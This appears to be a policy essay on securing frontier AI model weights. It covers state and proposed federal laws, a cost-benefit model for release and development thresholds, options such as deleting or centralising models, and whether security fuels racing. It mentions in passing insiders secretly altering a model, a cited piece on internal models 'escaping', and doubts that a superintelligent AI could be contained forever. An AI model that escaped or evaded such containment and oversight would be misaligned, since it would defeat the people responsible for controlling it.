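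The word "capabilities" causes difficulty because a model can be behind in general but ahead in something dangerous. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used, which would seem to make Fable 5 exempt starting in November 2026. But Fable 5's score was measured with its safeguards on, and a thief would get the unfiltered weights it shares with Mythos 5. A regulator should therefore compare the bare weights on each dangerous ability separately, rather than compare the scores of the finished products.

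Security also prevents harms other than theft. A company may still use an exempt model to write software or check the work of other models, and someone who secretly altered the model could do damage from inside the company. Even a weak model could reveal a company's internal documents to a thief if it was trained on them. The exemption removes only the commitment in the code, though, and the Act still requires adequate security.

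### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

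SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security. A company that promised SL4 but reached only SL3 could face a penalty, while a company with weaker security would comply if it had promised SL2 and delivered it. The law therefore makes existing promises more reliable but gives cautious companies a reason to keep new ones modest.

The law's rule on reporting incidents has a larger gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A spy who copied a model and used it quietly for research would not trigger a report. The rule would alert the state only after someone had used the model to hurt people, too late to warn them.

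New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made the theft of weights reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

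### Proposals for a federal law

No federal statute sets a security level for model weights. A law became more likely after the midterm elections of November 2026. Johnson notes that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had promised to make AI regulation a top priority for a new Democratic majority.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation that is the most detailed proposal on weight security from a leading developer. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would need a security programme that protects weights, training systems and internal development against outsiders and insiders, "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Companies would have to describe their programmes publicly in general terms and give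 a government agency the details on request. They would also have to test their defences regularly with simulated attacks and tell the agency what kinds of weakness the tests found.

Anthropic's proposal would close the gap in California's reporting rules. Any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the company would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it. This would give the government a record of thefts, but only those that companies notice.

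The proposal does not mention SL4, even though Anthropic's policy recommends roughly that level for the whole industry once models can automate research. Nor would poor security be grounds for the agency to block a model, unless a risk assessment or an outside evaluator found that the deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise. If the company cannot commit to SL4 because its rivals might not follow, the obvious remedy would be a law that bound all of them. Anthropic may think that a fixed level would become outdated or that nobody could meet it yet, but the law could set a later date for meeting it.

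Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Weight security is not one of the five, although audits could cover it. Johnson reports that Amodei considered slowing development either by limiting the computing power available for AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of new models until developers had built matching safeguards. He prefers the second option, which closely resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise, except that it would apply to every developer and a government body would decide when a pause was necessary.

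## Setting a release threshold when security is limited

A developer with a dangerous model must decide whether to publish the weights and whether to have the model at all. Poor security weakens the case for withholding the weights, because withholding them prevents less harm if thieves will probably take them anyway. But it strengthens the case for not training the model, or for deleting it, because then there are no weights to steal.

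The release threshold is the level of dangerous ability above which a developer does not publish the weights. The development threshold is the level above which the developer should not train or keep a model without stronger security. As security gets worse, the release threshold rises and the development threshold falls.

### How far the thresholds move

Suppose a model would bring society benefits worth *V* if its developer withheld the weights, and publishing them would add benefits worth *L*, such as independent research and competition. If everyone had the weights, they would do harm *h* in total. If the developer withholds them, the expected harm is *p* × *h*, as before. The three choices are then worth:

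- *V* + *L* − *h* for publishing the weights
- *V* − *p* × *h* for withholding them
- nothing for not building the model

Withholding is better than publishing if *h* is above the release threshold, *L* / (1 − *p*). It is better than not building the model if *h* is below the development threshold, *V* / *p*. The next table uses invented values of 60 for *V* and 20 for *L*.

| Chance of losing the weights (*p*) | Publish if the harm is | Withhold if the harm is | Don't build if the harm is |
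|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | below 21 | 21 to 1,200 | above 1,200 |
| 40% | below 33 | 33 to 150 | above 150 |
| 75% or more | below 80 | – | above 80 |

As the chance of theft rises, the range of harm in which withholding is the best choice shrinks from both ends, and it disappears at 75%. Publishing is never the best choice for a model whose harm exceeds 80, the total benefit of publishing it. Poor security can therefore justify publishing a moderately risky model, but not one that would do more harm than good if everyone had it. People who argue that China will steal a model anyway usually compare only publishing and withholding, and leave out the option of not building it.

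When several attackers want a model, *p* is the average of their chances of getting it, weighted by the harm each would do. It is close to a state's chance if states would do most of the harm, and close to a criminal group's if criminals would.

Estimating *h* is harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the Chinese developer Zhipu and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, argues that a developer should accept less dangerous ability in a published model than in a hosted one. Publication reaches every kind of user at once, and a professional team can strip out the safeguards and repost the model for people who could not have done this themselves. A developer should therefore judge a model by what a well-resourced team could get out of it through fine-tuning. The same applies to stolen weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report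 2026*, they pose similar risks to open ones, and thieves lack the legal and commercial reasons that companies have to use a model safely.

Tse and colleagues also let the threshold depend on society's defences. For example, a model that is too dangerous to publish today might be acceptable once DNA suppliers screen their orders.

### Publishing the weights

A developer that cannot protect a dangerous model can publish it, withhold it anyway, delay or limit training, move the model to a more secure operator, or improve its own security first.

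Zuckerberg and Andreessen made the best-known case for publishing models that spies could steal. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a reason unrelated to spying: only open weights make an AI truly the user's property. If AI becomes central to life, this could determine whether people are independent or subject to the companies that control it. The post concedes that publication also removes any chance of keeping the model from criminals.

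Publishing is easiest to defend when an equally dangerous model is already openly available, since withholding the weights then protects nothing, however good the security. OpenAI relied partly on this comparison when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It had fine-tuned the model to do malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The larger version of gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge (Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*), and leading Chinese open models did about as well.

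Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this is a moving target, and that the company judged it without outside oversight. Each release raises the level against which the next developer compares its own model. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks acceptable, so a series of comparisons could end at a level that nobody would have accepted in one step.

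A developer can also release a model in stages. Zhipu first let vetted security partners test GLM 5.3, then offered wider hosted access, and published the weights last. This gives defenders a head start, but it may not be enough. GLM 5.3 can turn newly published security fixes into attacks, and software makers constantly publish new ones, so no amount of early testing can eliminate this danger.

### Withholding the weights anyway

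OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the weights of their best models even though neither can reliably stop a capable state from stealing them. The argument for withholding them is that it still keeps them from most other people, and that the developer can decide to release them later.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that he worries most about someone using a model to do something terrible, which they can still do after its developer has built a better one. A developer that withholds a dangerous model therefore has to keep guarding it after retiring it, or delete it, at least until an equally capable model is openly available.

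The main risk of this option is that the developer overestimates its own security. Nevo doubts that the head of any leading AI company knows 50 employees well enough to be 98% confident in each. Even with 50 such people, giving them all full access to the weights would mean almost a two-thirds chance that at least one leaked them. A government that believes the weights are safe may also put off preparing for attacks that use the model.

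### Delaying or limiting training

Anthropic's original policy and OpenAI's rule for Critical models both call for a halt when security is not ready. Delay is the only option that prevents both theft and misuse completely, but it gives up the model's benefits, and competitors may build the same thing in the meantime. A general slowdown would address that concern about competitors. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an open letter calling for controls on the pace of AI development.

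A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the model's training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because fine-tuning cannot bring back something the model never learned. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning much better than models patched after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Filtering protects against people who steal the weights as well as people who download a published model.

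However, filtering doesn't stop someone from giving the model the missing documents and asking it to work with them, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which training material produces which ability. Filtering probably works better against biological weapons than against hacking. The knowledge needed to make a virus more dangerous is a small part of biology, whereas a model that writes and debugs software well already has much of what a hacker needs.

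### Moving the model to a more secure operator

Some people want the US government to run or closely supervise the most advanced AI work. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls the leading American developers "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and notes that a US congressional commission on China has recommended a Manhattan Project for human-level AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the private sector may be unable to secure very powerful AI.

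In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought examines what would happen if all Western AGI development moved into one project. There would be fewer systems to guard, and the project could use the government's best security. But it would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke serious attacks before its defences were ready. Forethought expects centralisation to protect the weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which would have the skill to steal them and a stronger motive to try.

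Forethought's main objection to centralisation is that one project would hold too much power. No competitor would have the expertise to expose its abuses, and it would have little reason to sell its best models to anyone else. In the worst case, a small group could use it to seize control of the country. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though it is very unsure. It suggests that the government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it.

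A single company could also rent space in a highly secure government data centre of the kind Nevo proposes. This would concentrate less power, because the companies would remain competitors. The move only helps if the company then deletes its other copies of the weights, since otherwise thieves would have one more place to steal them from.

### Improving security first

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage responds to people who think that nobody can protect AI from sophisticated states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He agrees that developers can't keep most of their research ideas secret. But he thinks they can protect the much larger weight files with measures like those of SL4, and could accept more inconvenience when a model is more sensitive.

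Brundage mentions certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. They guard secret keys that would be worth billions to a thief, yet much of the internet relies on those keys every day. This shows that people can use a secret constantly without exposing it. But a key is tiny and can stay inside a special device, whereas a leading model runs on thousands of chips. Brundage writes that confidential computing does not yet work for models of that size.

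Improving security takes time, and a thief can steal the weights before the work is done. This option therefore protects a dangerous model only if the developer delays training it or keeps very few copies of it until the defences are ready.

### Two models and three levels of security

Suppose that Model A could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, and that Model B could give a government an advantage in hacking. Zhang argues that developers should write down which attackers they have in mind before they test a model, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. This example assumes the following, with invented numbers, for the time before an equal open model appears:

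- If the developer published Model A, 100 groups would try to make the pathogen, and each would have a 1% chance of success.
- Ten of these groups could attempt to steal the weights. Each would have a 40% chance of succeeding against a developer at SL2, 5% at SL3 and 1% at SL4.
- A rival state would try to steal either model, with a 95% chance of success at SL2, 80% at SL3 and 25% at SL4.
- The state would not use Model A, but there is a 10% chance that its stolen copy would become public.

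| | Model A: chance that a group makes the pathogen | Model B: chance that the rival state has the model |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 63% | 100% |
| Withheld at SL2 | 10% | 95% |
| Withheld at SL3 | 6% | 80% |
| Withheld at SL4 | 2% | 25% |

Withholding Model A prevents most of the danger even at SL2. Releasing it would give everyone access. If it is withheld, the state will almost certainly steal it, but the theft does not give it to any of the 100 groups unless the stolen copy leaks.

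At SL3, the groups rarely succeed in stealing Model A themselves, and over 90% of the remaining risk comes from the state losing control of its copy. SL4 reduces this risk by making the state less likely to have a copy. Security against states can therefore be worth having even for a model that no state would misuse.

Withholding Model B at SL2 makes almost no difference to whether the rival state gets it. At SL3, withholding gives a one-in-five chance of keeping the model from that state, and at SL4 a three-in-four chance. The table leaves out two other effects of publishing. Criminals and weaker governments would get the model, which is a reason to withhold it at any security level. But defenders would also get it, which they would not after a secret theft. Publishing may therefore be defensible if the state is almost certain to steal the model, though hosted access for vetted defenders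 is still the safer way to help them.

Withholding Model A is better than publishing it at every security level, but a developer at SL2 should not have it at all. Few products are worth a 10% chance of a man-made epidemic, and even 2% is probably too much. Once a group has got usable instructions out of Model A, it no longer needs the model, so finding the thief would not undo the damage. The developer should delete the model or train a version without the dangerous biology.

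Whether to build Model B depends more on what the rival would do otherwise. If the rival is about to build an equal model, not building Model B delays the rival very little and leaves defenders without one. If the rival is years behind, building Model B at SL2 mostly gives the rival an ability it would not have had.

### The objection that this rewards neglect

Developers choose how much to spend on security. If poor security makes publication more acceptable, a careless developer seems to be allowed to publish models that a careful one must withhold. With the values used for the thresholds, a developer that let its chance of losing the weights rise from 5% to 40% could publish a model with a harm of 30, which it previously had to withhold. A company that wanted to publish could neglect its security and then argue that withholding was pointless.

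Companies already have reasons to spend too little on security. Brundage points out that the public may never hear of a theft, in which case the theft harms users and national security but not the company.

The objection is weaker if the developer must respect both thresholds. The same neglect lowers the development threshold from 1,200 to 150, so the careless developer may publish a few more of its milder models but may no longer build many of the more dangerous ones. This only works if someone outside the company enforces the development threshold, because a company that polices itself can apply the release threshold and ignore the development one. But few companies would neglect security just to be allowed to publish. A company that earns its money from hosted access does not want to give its best model away. The temptation is greatest for companies that already prefer open weights.

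A remedy is to use different standards for the two decisions. An outside judge would assess the decision to publish by the security the developer could reasonably have had, and the decision to build by the security it actually has. If the developer in the example could reasonably have kept its risk to 5%, its release threshold would stay at 21, and it would still have to withhold the model with a harm of 30. But its development threshold would fall to 150, and it would gain nothing by neglecting security.

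This rule sometimes requires the worse choice for a particular model. At the developer's actual risk of 40%, publishing that model is worth 50 and withholding it only 48. Following the rule loses 2 but gives developers a reason to invest in security. The loss grows as security gets worse, reaching 12.5 at a risk of 75%, so the rule should come with a deadline for fixing the security problem.

RAND's security levels could help define reasonable security. RAND does not say which level a developer needs, and it accepts that a company may reach the same goal with different measures. But its lists can help identify a company that consistently falls short of what experts expect. Given RAND's 2024 estimate that most of the urgent steps would take about a year, a leading company could reasonably have reached SL3 by the end of 2026. Nobody can fairly demand SL5 yet, and whether they can demand SL4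 is debatable. A small company that can't afford SL3 could pay a better-secured operator to protect the weights, or not build the model.

Security should not count as reasonable just because it is usual, since the standard would then fall if every company neglected security. In 1932, an American appeals court ruled on a case in which two tugboats without working radios had missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Most tugboat owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held the owners of these two liable because radios were cheap and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

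Someone other than the developer should also make this judgment. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards for open release, with stricter conditions for more capable models, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes tiers based on demonstrated safety and context. A body that set such standards could also inspect a developer's security.

### What security costs

Brundage thinks the biggest drawback of security is the slower research already mentioned, not the expense of equipment or staff. He thinks a company could not sustain a measure that halved its speed while its competitors are only months behind. Companies therefore tighten security gradually, doing as much as they think they can without slowing research too much.

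He also argues that developers don't have to bear this cost alone. A government could pay for tools that every company needs, such as well-tested software that lets employees query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Countries with good safeguards for nuclear weapons have helped others secure theirs for similar reasons. Some security measures make work easier, such as letting employees log in once for everything. Only models above the development threshold need the strictest protection, so a company doesn't have to apply it to most of its research.

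Security also reduces scrutiny. Withholding weights already keeps most outside researchers from examining them, and strict internal secrecy leaves fewer employees able to notice a problem and warn anyone.

Tse and colleagues suggest structured access for vetted researchers and auditors, who could examine a model without taking a copy away. This suits planned tests of known dangers, but is less able to replace the thousands of people who experiment with an open model and find things nobody thought to test. A developer that chooses its own inspectors may also prefer friendly ones, though a law could give that choice to somebody else.

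### Whether secure weights encourage racing

Jordan raises another objection in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, which is that better security encourages countries and companies to race to build powerful AI. Suppose that being the only one with a certain model is worth 100 units to a country. If its rival has an 80% chance of stealing the weights, the country can expect to keep only 20 units. If security reduces that chance to 15%, it can expect to keep 85. Jordan adds that even small improvements in security make racing more appealing, because fewer actors can then take the winner's prize. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern asks those who want to race what good it does to win and then stand by while rivals catch up. Better security would partly answer that question, because it would make it harder for rivals to catch up by stealing the weights.

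Theft may also calm a race by giving each side information. A country that can't tell how advanced its rival's AI is may assume the worst and speed up, and the rival may do the same in response. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the long period of uncertainty before human-level AI as a major source of danger, because it makes miscalculation more likely. Some people conclude that it would be safest for the major powers to have access to one another's models.

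A country that steals a rival's AI model learns how good it is, but also gets the model itself and can use it to build a better one. Counting a rival's missiles, by contrast, gives a country only information. Governments could instead let each other test their models through hosted access, which would provide some of the same information without giving away the weights. This would be hard to arrange, since neither side could easily prove that it was showing its best model.

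The other main reply is Aschenbrenner's point that a longer lead leaves more time for safety. Forethought thinks stronger security would probably reduce racing for this reason. Suppose the leader has a model that automates most AI research and needs eight more months at full speed to build one far beyond human ability. Its rival has fewer chips and, if it stole the first model, might need anywhere from 10 to 160 months to build the second. The leader has to plan for 10, so it can spare only two months for safety work. If security prevented the theft and the rival first had to spend at least 12 months building an equal model, the leader could spare 14 months.

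A theft followed by better security may be the worst combination. The rival would have a model good enough to speed up its research, and each side would then hide its further progress from the other. Governments are likely to tighten security after a major theft, so weights left exposed now would probably not stay exposed for the rest of the race.

Security is more likely to reduce racing if the leader is far ahead and uses its lead to be careful. It could make racing worse between two countries that are nearly level, because it makes winning more important without giving either of them time to spare. A leader that has no plan for the extra months gains little safety from them. Thiergart sees strong security mainly as a way to gain time. She doubts that anyone could contain a superintelligent AI forever, but thinks developers could use the delay to find better solutions.

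The racing argument applies only to security that can stop a serious competitor, which for a leading state means SL4 or SL5. Terrorists and extortionists are not trying to build the first superhuman AI, so keeping the weights from them does not intensify the race. Even if the argument is right about states, it gives a developer no reason to remain below SL3.
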